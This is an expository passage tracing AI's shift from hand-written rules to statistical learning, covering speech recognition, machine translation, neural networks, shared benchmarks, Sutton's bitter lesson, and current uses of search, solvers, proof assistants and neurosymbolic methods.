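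The result supports what psychologists had suggested about experts, since the pathologists' diagnoses contained knowledge that their descriptions had left out. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, later reported learned rules that were as accurate as human experts in three areas of medicine. All these programs still produced symbolic rules, so a specialist could read and correct them. But the programs needed somebody to choose a short list of attributes first, and a recording of speech doesn't come with one.

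### Speech recognition in the 1970s

In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, misinterpreting fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. Allen Newell chaired the planning group, which recommended combining many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to grammar and meaning.

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie-Mellon built two of the contenders. In Hearsay-II, separate modules for levels such as syllables, words and grammar wrote their guesses into a shared memory called a blackboard. The program started from the parts of a sentence with the most reliable guesses and worked outwards. Harpy combined its grammar, its pronunciations and its rules for how neighbouring words affect each other in advance, in one network of 15,000 nodes. Building the network took 13 hours of computing. Every path through it was a permitted sentence.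 Harpy then followed the recording from left to right, and at each step dropped every path whose score fell too far below the best one. This method, called beam search, usually considered only about 3 per cent of the nodes.

| System | Sentences tested | Sentences with the wrong meaning | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
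| HWIM | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. HWIM had a harder task, since an average of 196 words could come next at any point, compared with 33 for Harpy. Hearsay-II worked on the same task as Harpy, so comparing those two is fairer. Hearsay-II's builders thought that Harpy did better because it could keep paths that looked poor at first, had better rules for the junctions between words, and needed so little computation that its builders could test and tune it far more. People had written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations, so its success showed the value of putting all the knowledge into one structure and searching it efficiently, rather than the value of learning.

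### Hidden Markov models

Harpy borrowed the single network from Dragon, a Carnegie-Mellon system that James and Janet Baker developed in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Dragon used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of states, roughly its successive sounds. In each short slice of time, the current state produces a measurement and then either continues or gives way to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are called "hidden" because the program receives only the measurements.

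Suppose the word "see" has two states, *s* and *ee*. The *s* state produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a hum with probability 0.1, while the *ee* state produces a hiss with probability 0.2 and a hum with probability 0.8. After each time slice, the first state continues with probability 0.6 or changes to the second with probability 0.4. The second state lasts until the end of the word. The microphone picks up a hiss, a hiss and a hum. The probability that the states were *s*, *s*, *ee* and produced these sounds is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.156. For *s*, *ee*, *ee*, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.058. The probability of these sounds if the word is "see" is the sum, about 0.21. For a word with the same two states in the opposite order, it is about 0.008, so the program chooses "see".

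An algorithm called expectation-maximization estimates these probabilities from many recordings. It starts with rough values, uses them to estimate which state produced each part of each recording, recalculates the values from those estimates, and repeats. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable as before. Engineers therefore need recordings and transcripts, but no rules about what an *s* sounds like.

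Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed Markov models for speech recognition from the early 1970s. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that IBM's managers thought the group would need linguists and lent it three, and that only four of its early members knew anything about speech. Many linguists and AI researchers doubted that such a simple model could work, because human grammar has structure that no finite chain of states can capture. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, answer that a Markov model can approximate language without being a theory of it, and that designers can add states to represent anything from the past that matters.

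By 1987 Carnegie-Mellon's Sphinx could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Huang and colleagues think the most important cause of progress in speech recognition since 1976 was statistical learning, supported by more data and computing. They point out that a recogniser still has to search an astronomical number of possible word sequences, using graph-search methods from AI and operations research. Beam search was the standard method for decades. When neural networks improved speech recognition after 2010, they at first replaced only the part that scored sounds, and engineers kept the Markov models and the search.

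### Translation through a noisy channel

In the late 1980s members of the IBM speech group applied the same approach to translation. An anonymous referee of their 1988 conference paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". They imagined that every French sentence *f* had started as an English sentence *e*, which a noisy telephone line had garbled into French. To translate is then to recover the most probable original. By Bayes' theorem, this is the English sentence that maximises

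P(*e*) × P(*f*|*e*)

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1990) described a system with a language model, a translation model and a search for the best English sentence. The language model P(*e*) measures how likely *e* is as English, and the translation model P(*f*|*e*) measures how likely *f* is as its French translation. Using two models helps because the translation model can treat word order crudely if the language model gives bad English a low probability.

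Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, explain how they trained a later version on 2,205,733 pairs of English and French sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The pairs don't show which word translates which, so the program has to work this out by expectation-maximization. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first it treats every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It therefore gives each English word half the credit for each French word in its pair. Over both pairs "the" collects a full point for *la*, and half a point each for *maison* and *fleur*, so its probability of becoming *la* rises to a half. Repeating the process gives:

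| | Probability that "the" becomes *la* | Probability that "house" becomes *maison* |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| after one pass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| after two passes | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| after three passes | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The program uses the fact that *la* appears with "the" in both pairs, since it has no dictionary. Candide's full model also estimated how many French words each English word produces ("not" usually becomes *ne* and *pas*) and how far words move in translation. Training took about 3,600 processor-hours.

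Candide's language model predicted each word from the two before it, but even this needed more text than IBM had. The training text contained about 75 million different three-word sequences, of which 54 million occurred only once, so Candide blended these counts with counts of pairs and single words. To translate, it built English sentences word by word and kept the most promising ones. Only 5 per cent of its errors arose because the search missed a sentence that the models preferred, and the rest came from the models.

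IBM also reintroduced some linguistics, because the raw method had to learn separately that "speaks" becomes *parle* and "speak" becomes *parlent*. Before the statistical part began, new steps reduced verbs to their basic forms, translated names and numbers by rule, and rearranged phrases such as "my aunt's pen" to resemble *le stylo de ma tante*.

### Did statistical translation win?

Starting in 1992, DARPA, then briefly called ARPA, tested Candide against Systran, a commercial system whose rules had been growing since the 1960s. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 test. Eleven native English speakers rated the fluency of each sentence and how much of an expert translation's meaning each version kept, then answered questions about the texts. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports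 the next round, which added several commercial systems, including Socatra's XLT. All scores run from 0 to 1, but the formula changed between the two rounds, so scores in the table can be compared only within a year.

| Test | System | Fluency | Adequacy of meaning | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Candide | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
| 1993 | Systran | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| January 1994 | Candide | 0.524 | 0.638 | 0.781 |
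| January 1994 | XLT | 0.554 | 0.786 | 0.851 |

IBM's Candide wrote slightly smoother English than Systran in 1993 but lost more of the meaning. In 1994 XLT beat Candide on fluency, preserving meaning and comprehension, though Candide beat Systran on comprehension. Wilks (1993), a sceptic, conceded that the IBM method had done rather better than many expected, but noted that the purely statistical version had not equalled Systran and that IBM was turning it into a hybrid.

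Candide had come close to the best rule-based systems after about five years' work, while Systran had needed decades. Candide's method could also work for any pair of languages with enough translated text. But Candide was not clearly improving faster, since its fluency score rose by 0.069 between 1992 and 1993 and Systran's rose by 0.074.

Statistical translation took the lead gradually, as more translated text became available online. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system in 2007. In *20 Years of Statistical Machine Translation*, Koehn (2009) was still describing yearly contests between research systems and commercial products, and asked whether their task, news translation, was fair to both.

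The method of scoring translations also favoured statistical systems. From 2002 many researchers relied on BLEU, a formula that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and two colleagues at Edinburgh showed that BLEU rated Systran, a rule-based system, far lower relative to statistical systems than people did. Rule-based systems lost points for correct synonyms that the human translation didn't use, while researchers could tune statistical systems to score well on BLEU.

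### Neural networks

Neural networks offered another way to avoid writing rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

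For example, a network with two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, multiplies an input of 1 by both and outputs 0.2. The right answer is 1, so the output is 0.8 too low. Raising either weight changes the output in proportion to the other, so the method raises the first weight in proportion to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the second in proportion to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.66 and 0.6, and the output rises to about 0.4. Large networks repeat this for millions or billions of weights.

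Neural networks appealed to researchers because the layers between input and output could develop their own ways of representing the input. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text from examples. It got about 78 per cent of the sounds right on new text from the same speaker. Digital's DECtalk, which relied on hand-written rules and a dictionary of exceptions, spoke better but had taken years to build. As in translation, learning from examples took less work than writing rules but gave somewhat worse results.

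Neural networks stayed small for lack of data and computing power, and in the 1990s other statistical methods often worked just as well. The decisive result came in 2012, in a yearly contest to label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on about 1.2 million images, and its five guesses left out the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test photographs. The next best team, whose program used hand-designed visual features, missed 26.2 per cent.

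### Shared tests

The photograph contest belonged to a tradition that DARPA had revived in the 1980s. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had chaired the 1966 committee whose report ended most American funding for machine translation. In 1969 he accused speech researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit. When Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted work on speech and language in the mid-1980s, he chose a format that made it hard to win funding that way. Every group worked on the same task with the same data, and a neutral government body scored the results on sentences the groups had not seen. The groups then explained their methods to one another.

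Progress was easier to measure in speech recognition than in expert systems. Yu and colleagues had needed eight specialists to judge MYCIN on ten patients, and nobody ever ran another program on the same test. In speech, the standard measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system gets one word wrong and misses another in a ten-word sentence, its error rate is 20 per cent. Anyone could compute this overnight, so a group could try many small changes and keep those that helped. Funders could also see the error rate fall over time, which was easier to defend to their superiors than a promising demonstration.

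The format suited programs that learn, because when the organisers announced a new subject, a statistical group could retrain its system on the new data, while a rule-writing group had to interview experts and write new rules. But rules could still compete. In the 1998 DARPA contest for finding names in news articles, the best system combined hand-written rules with a statistical model. It scored 93 on a scale that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with about 97 for people.

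ARPA's translation tests also stopped measuring how much the systems helped human translators. In 1992 and 1993, the tests included people working with the research systems, and in 1993 novice translators using Candide's tools needed only 62.5 per cent of their usual time. White and colleagues dropped this comparison in 1994 because it measured the translators' skill and the quality of the user interface as well as the translation program. Their reasoning was sound for a study of the underlying method, but the tests no longer rewarded what would have helped translators most at the time.

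The same thing happened in machine learning. An archive at the University of California, Irvine, which held the soybean data that Edwards examined, let anyone test a new program on dozens of standard problems. Pat Langley, who helped start the field's main journal, complained in 2011 that researchers now compared classification scores and had lost interest in reasoning, problem solving and readable results. Explaining its conclusions, as MYCIN did, would not raise a program's accuracy score.

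### What the publication record shows

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), David Hall, Daniel Jurafsky and Christopher Manning measured how computational linguistics changed from 1978 to 2006. They used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics and to estimate how much of each paper in the field's main archive belonged to each topic. Probabilistic methods began to grow more common in 1988, and work on semantics and understanding declined sharply until 2001.

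Researchers moved towards probability five years before ARPA's 1993 test, and even in that test the main statistical translator conveyed less of the meaning than its rule-based rival. Better translations therefore cannot explain the move. Success in speech recognition is a likelier reason. In 2012, Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Jurafsky tracked individual authors in the same archive and found that the government-sponsored contests of 1989 to 1994 brought new people into the field and connected its older topics with the later probabilistic ones. This supports the view that funding and shared tests caused much of the shift, although a study of authors can't show what would have happened without the funding and tests.

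The best-known count for AI as a whole is in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), by the French sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières. *Neurons Spike Back* compares how many scientific publications cited leading authors on neural networks with how many cited leading symbolic authors. Symbolic AI led from the 1960s until neural networks overtook it in the 1990s, well before their famous successes. Citations measure academic influence rather than use, and many readers of neural network research were in physics and engineering and had never worked on AI. Because the study compares only two camps, it also leaves out much of the work between them, such as Bayesian networks and Quinlan's decision trees.

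Institutions changed more slowly. Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon had worked, founded the first academic department of machine learning in 2006. In 2025 Avigad, who teaches there, searched the university's web pages on its AI programmes and did not find the word "logic".

### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation of these events is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that can use ever cheaper computing overtakes theirs. He named search and learning as such methods and took his examples from chess, Go, speech and vision.

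Sutton's argument explains well why expert systems stopped improving. Doubling the speed of Digital's computers added no rules to XCON, but the same doubling lets a learning program train on more data. The argument also fits the history of speech recognition from the 1980s onwards, but Sutton misdescribes the DARPA contest of the 1970s. He says that statistical methods won it by doing much more computing, when in fact Harpy won using hand-written knowledge and a third as much computing as Hearsay-II.

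Rodney Brooks replied a few days later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still supplying knowledge. The image networks that won after 2012 were convolutional, so their designers had built in the fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also chose the network's structure and labelled the photographs. In 2020, Google researchers tested something close to this point with a network that had almost no built-in knowledge of images. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million pictures, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million. Built-in knowledge substituted for data and lost its value as data grew, much as Sutton would predict.

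Many subjects don't have 300 million examples to learn from. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, learned from about 170,000 known structures, and its designers built in a lot of knowledge about geometry and evolution. Its 2024 successor dropped some of that machinery and became more accurate and more general, which again supports Sutton's argument. But AlphaFold 2 came first because its designers used the knowledge they had instead of waiting for a method that needed less of it.

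Large language models are the strongest evidence for the bitter lesson, but they also complicate it. Since 2020 the same general method, with more computing power and more text, has overtaken specialised systems for translation, question answering and much else. The text, however, is human knowledge, written down by millions of people who were not trying to build AI. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models build in a great deal of human knowledge and might lose to systems that learn from their own experience. On this reading, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck disappeared because people had already written down most of what the programs needed, in a form that earlier programs could not use.

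Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves elsewhere, mostly to places that measurements don't record. Van Trijp raises a different objection in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), written with Luc Steels and Ann Dooms, warning that today's dominant approaches are crowding out alternatives. Neural networks were crowded out in the same way for decades, and they survived because a few groups kept working on them.

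Sutton counted search, symbolic AI's oldest method, among the methods that succeeded, although his lesson is often taken as a verdict against symbolic AI. Learning and symbolic methods can also work together. Avigad describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems. It learned which steps to try, and Lean checked its proofs using hand-written rules of logic.

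## Which of these techniques are still in use, and in what role?

Most of these techniques are still used in 2026, often inside products that people don't call AI. The knowledge that people once wrote by hand is now usually learned or computed, while the search or logic around it has changed much less. Chess programs are the clearest example.

### Search

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, ran an alpha-beta search on special chips that examined more than 100 million positions a second. Its evaluation function added up about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file. The programmers set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

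DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess. It played 44 million games against itself and used them to train a neural network that estimates the likely result from any position and the probability that each move is best. Its search spends most of its time on the moves the network rates highest, and the results are used to train the network further. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program with a hand-written evaluation function, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

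In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta and replaced most of the evaluation function with a small neural network, a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, the Japanese form of chess. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to the king. A typical move changes only two inputs, because one piece leaves a square and arrives on another. The program therefore updates the first layer's stored totals instead of adding up the weights for some thirty pieces again. Rete saves work in the same way. The network runs on an ordinary processor, and the developers reported that the new version, playing against its predecessor, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

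The first of these networks learned from positions that Stockfish had scored with its old formula, so they inherited some human chess knowledge. The developers deleted the formula in 2023. They still write rules about which moves to skip, but they keep a change only if it does well enough in thousands of test games.

Road navigation systems now largely rely on preprocessing the map instead of the straight-line distance estimates used in A*. Many route planners store shortcuts between important junctions in advance, and can then find the best route across Europe in about a millisecond. A* remains common in video games and robotics, where the map may change too often for preprocessing.

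### Solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a set of clauses about particular things and looks for an assignment of true or false to each statement that satisfies every clause. It guesses a value, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published a solver that also learns a new clause from each contradiction. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, derives the new clause by resolution.

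Suppose someone is planning a dinner under three conditions:

1. not Ann or Bob (if Ann comes, Bob comes)
2. not Ann or Carol (if Ann comes, Carol comes)
3. not Bob or not Carol (they won't both come)

The solver has already guessed whether each of ten other guests is coming, and now guesses that Ann is. Bob and Carol must then come too, which violates clause 3. Resolving clause 3 with clause 2 gives "not Ann or not Bob", and resolving that with clause 1 gives "not Ann". The solver stores this clause and never again guesses that Ann is coming. A program that only backtracked could meet the same contradiction in each of the 1,024 combinations of the other ten guests.

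When no solution exists, the learned clauses amount to a resolution proof, which a much simpler program can check. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this to show that the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be split into two groups, neither containing three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², when *n* is at most 7,824 but not when it is larger. Their proof filled about 200 terabytes.

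The solvers also inherit the limits of resolution. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that any resolution proof that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only *n* holes grows exponentially in length with *n*. A solver that relies on clause learning alone therefore can't prove this in a practical amount of time for a few dozen pigeons.

Chip designers use solvers to search for inputs that make a circuit violate its specification. Amazon Web Services (AWS) translates its customers' access rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether an outsider could reach their data. Neha Rungta of AWS reported in 2022 that its solvers were handling a billion queries a day. Learned models have not replaced solvers here, because the customer wants to know that no exception exists, and a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can't establish that. Resolution with variables and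 unification, as Robinson designed it, is still used in theorem provers such as Vampire and E.

Constraint programming applies similar methods to problems whose variables can take many values, such as a train's departure time. The limit on circuit boards in AT&T's PROSE was such a constraint. In Scallan's *Thinking big* (2026), Gene Freuder, a pioneer of the field, said it deserved a motto like "constraint programming inside" because people use it without realising. He had heard, for example, that it scheduled the locomotives on French railways.

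Freuder long hoped that people could simply state a problem and the computer would solve it, and he thinks chatbots are now bringing this about. With a solver, someone still has to express the problem as variables and constraints, and he warns that a poor formulation could take the age of the universe to solve. Automated planners now calculate their own heuristics, but they too need people to describe the actions. They are mostly used where writing these descriptions is worth the effort. In May 1999, for instance, NASA's Remote Agent planned and ran activities on the Deep Space 1 probe without instructions from the ground.

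### Unification in compilers and proof assistants

Programmers in languages such as Haskell and Rust use unification every day, because the compiler relies on it to work out types they leave out. Suppose a programmer defines `twice(f, x)` as `f(f(x))`. The compiler gives `x` an unknown type *A*. Since `x` is passed to `f`, `f` must turn an *A* into some type *B*. `f` then takes that result as its input, so *B* must be the same as *A*. The compiler infers that `twice` works for any function whose result has the same type as its input.

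If the programmer writes `x(x)` instead, *A* would have to equal the type of functions from *A* to *B*, which contains *A*. The occurs check rejects this. Prolog usually skips this check for speed, but Haskell's compiler keeps it and reports the error.

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. In Lean, the one most popular with mathematicians, a user who has to show that 3 + 5 = 5 + 3 can cite the library theorem *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and unification finds that *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. Lean's variables can also stand for functions. No algorithm can always decide whether such expressions unify, so Lean uses rules of thumb that sometimes fail. These failures don't let false theorems through, because a small core program, the kernel, checks every finished proof separately.

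### Rules in business and medicine

Business-rule engines are direct descendants of expert-system shells. Drools, a widely used open-source engine, began with the Rete algorithm and moved in 2013 to a variant that delays matching until a rule needs it. Banks and insurers use such engines to decide who qualifies for a product and on what terms. In many lenders' systems, a learned model now estimates the risk, while written rules apply the law and company policy. American lenders must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, which is easy when a named rule made the decision. Most figures on how widely companies use these engines come from vendors rather than independent sources.

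MYCIN's descendants in hospitals are much simpler than it was. Most are single rules that warn a doctor about things like a penicillin prescription for an allergic patient. They read the patient's electronic record, so the doctor doesn't have to type anything, but connecting them to the record still takes work. In the Arden Syntax, a standard for such rules dating from 1989, references to the hospital's own database go inside curly braces, and each hospital has to rewrite them.

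Computerised decision support appears to have a modest benefit. Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials in 2020 and found that it raised the share of patients receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug alerts.

Learned models have not always done better in hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely installed model for predicting sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. This was one product, and its maker later revised it, but hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders tested it this way.

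Written knowledge also had a later boom with the Semantic Web, a plan for publishing facts on web pages in a form that programs could reason with. OWL, its main language for defining concepts, comes from the same family of logics as the C-Classic language behind PROSE. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a research boom between 2000 and 2010 that then faded. It compares 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs and finds that none included this boom. Parts of the Semantic Web survive in the structured data that shops and news sites publish for search engines.

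### Language models with symbolic checkers

A language model can write a convincing proof that contains an error. A proof checker such as Lean makes this weakness manageable, because the model can propose a proof, use Lean's error report to revise it, and try again until Lean's kernel accepts it. Coding agents work the same way with compilers, type checkers and tests.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a batch of results from an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, the batch contained 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

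Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would notice the mistake. An overly strict definition is more dangerous, because if nothing satisfies it, any claim about all the objects that satisfy it is true and easy to prove.

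Some code also proves less than a reader might assume. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Lean's kernel can also have faults, and Lean's developers described one in August 2026.

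AI agents have also translated famous human proofs into Lean.

| Work | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | about 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Dozens of agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, largely without supervision, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that agents found many small errors in the published arguments and 34 deviations that needed more attention. The most substantial was in a step called the Unbalanced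 Group Theorem, where the agents' proof had to take a different route.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all experts in formal proof, doubt that such code is worth much afterwards. They expect little further use for Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. Hardly anyone questioned the theorem, so a formal version is valuable mainly if people can build on it. They also describe a team that was formalising a result on packing spheres when a company's AI produced a complete version. Cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again, so the team threw that code away and continued, still with help from AI.

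They see more value where a proof is new and hard to read. They call the written proof of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, mostly incomprehensible. There seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, largely because of the Lean version.

Individual mathematicians have begun to use the same tools. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading model can verify their own papers.

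### Has the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck gone?

In mathematics, the labour of writing formal knowledge is largely no longer an obstacle. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years to reach some 30 million assertions. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, reports that agents wrote the formalisation's 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other entries in less than a month. These entries are hard to compare one for one with Cyc's, but the gap in effort is very large. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, arranged so that other proofs can reuse its theorems by importing them.

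Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because the knowledge was already written down. The classification project drew on 715 papers and books. A radiologist's skill at recognising a tumour isn't written down in this way, so a model that has only read books can't turn it into rules. It might learn the skill from labelled scans, but it would then store the skill as weights rather than rules.

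Mathematics also has a checker, which most subjects lack. Suppose a language model writes 500 rules for treating infections. Because its training data includes medical textbooks, the rules would probably cover replacing the fluids of McCarthy's cholera patient. But nothing like Lean's kernel can detect a wrong rule. Someone would have to compare the rules' advice with patients' outcomes or, as in MYCIN's evaluation, with specialists' opinions.

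Symbolic tools can do part of the checking. In the earlier computer configurer example, a new rule about hot boards silently stopped an old rule from adding a printer cable. A solver could find that fault by searching for a possible order that matches both rules, even if no customer has ever placed it. But the solver can't determine whether a printer board needs a cable. Someone who knows the product has to specify that, or the missing cable won't be discovered until a technician notices it on the factory floor.

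Software lies between these cases. Tests and type checkers catch many mistakes in code that a model writes, but they check only what somebody thought to specify. The bottleneck has therefore moved from recording knowledge to checking that it is correct, which in medicine or law still depends on scarce experts.

### A purely symbolic program on the ARC puzzles

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how far symbolic methods can go without any learned model. It uses ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, usually within a few minutes.

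The program AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It ranks candidates higher when they compress the examples well. If every shape has moved one square to the right, for example, a one-line instruction can replace hundreds of stored squares. AlexNot starts with simple candidates, varies the best ones and keeps the improvements. Hand-written pattern matchers suggest what to try, using ideas such as movement, counting and sameness.

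AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the 120 public puzzles, equivalent to solving 16, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, had removed every task solved in its original 2020 competition, so the remaining puzzles were not ones that simple search could solve.

Case and Danger compare this with the three best entries in the 2025 contest, which scored between 12.64 and 24.03 per cent, and estimate that AlexNot was over 5,000 times cheaper. But the 2025 entries faced hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones while writing a program. Scores are best compared within the same set of tasks. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three sets of 120 tasks: public, semi-private (used for the contest's live leaderboard) and private (used for the final result).

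| System | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | public | 13.33% |
| Symbolica's agent, using the language model Claude Opus 4.6 | public | 85.28% |
| AlexNot combined with the 2025 winner | semi-private | 31.53% |
| Frieder's agents | semi-private | 87.22% |
| 2025 winner | private | 24.03% |
| 2026 winner | private | 91.25% |

The final score comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that a learned model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on the live leaderboard, more than AlexNot and the 2025 winner combined. AlexNot still uses very little compute. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, had four graphics processors for twelve hours, or up to 12 minutes of one processor's time for each of the 240 hidden tasks.

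The learned systems still use programs. Frieder's agents write transformation programs and test them, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes an agent that also writes and runs code. Like AlexNot, these systems look for an explicit program that fits the examples. Their advantage is that a language model proposes candidate programs, while AlexNot relies on random variation and hand-written hints. Case and Danger themselves say that the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

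### The neurosymbolic debate

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic operations, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI. His early argument concerned variables, such as the *x* in the rule "output *x*", which works for any *x*. In the late 1990s he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The network answered 1110 when given 1111, whereas a person who has seen the pattern answers 1111. The unit for the last digit had never needed to produce a 1, and what the other units learned did not carry over to it.

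Geoffrey Hinton took the opposite view and, according to Marcus, told European Union leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be a huge mistake, like investing in combustion engines in the age of electric cars. Sun (2026) takes a third position in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that symbols are becoming less important inside machines and more important between machines and people.

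Marcus's broad prediction, that AI systems would combine learned and symbolic parts, has held up well. Stockfish, the ARC agents and the systems that write Lean proofs all do so. But the prediction rules out little, since even a chatbot with a calculator would count. His narrower claim, that networks need built-in operations on variables, has held up less well. The language models behind the ARC agents write correct programs full of variables, though nobody built operations on variables into them by hand. The symbolic parts are tools outside the network.

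Chess and mathematics also offer evidence for Hinton's side. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to choose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. But it had learned from about 15 billion position evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language. A year earlier AlphaProof solved three, working in Lean. The olympiad proofs were short enough for human markers to read, but a batch of 722 papers would be too long.

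Sun starts from what he calls the compression principle, the idea that every model of the world leaves things out and explicit reasoning makes up for what is missing. A human driver can't track every car at a junction, so a traffic light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green, and the driver reasons from that. Self-driving cars that exchange detailed information could decide directly whether it is safe to go. Sun concludes that richer models need less explicit reasoning. The traffic light stays for the sake of pedestrians and regulators, who still can't inspect what the cars compute.

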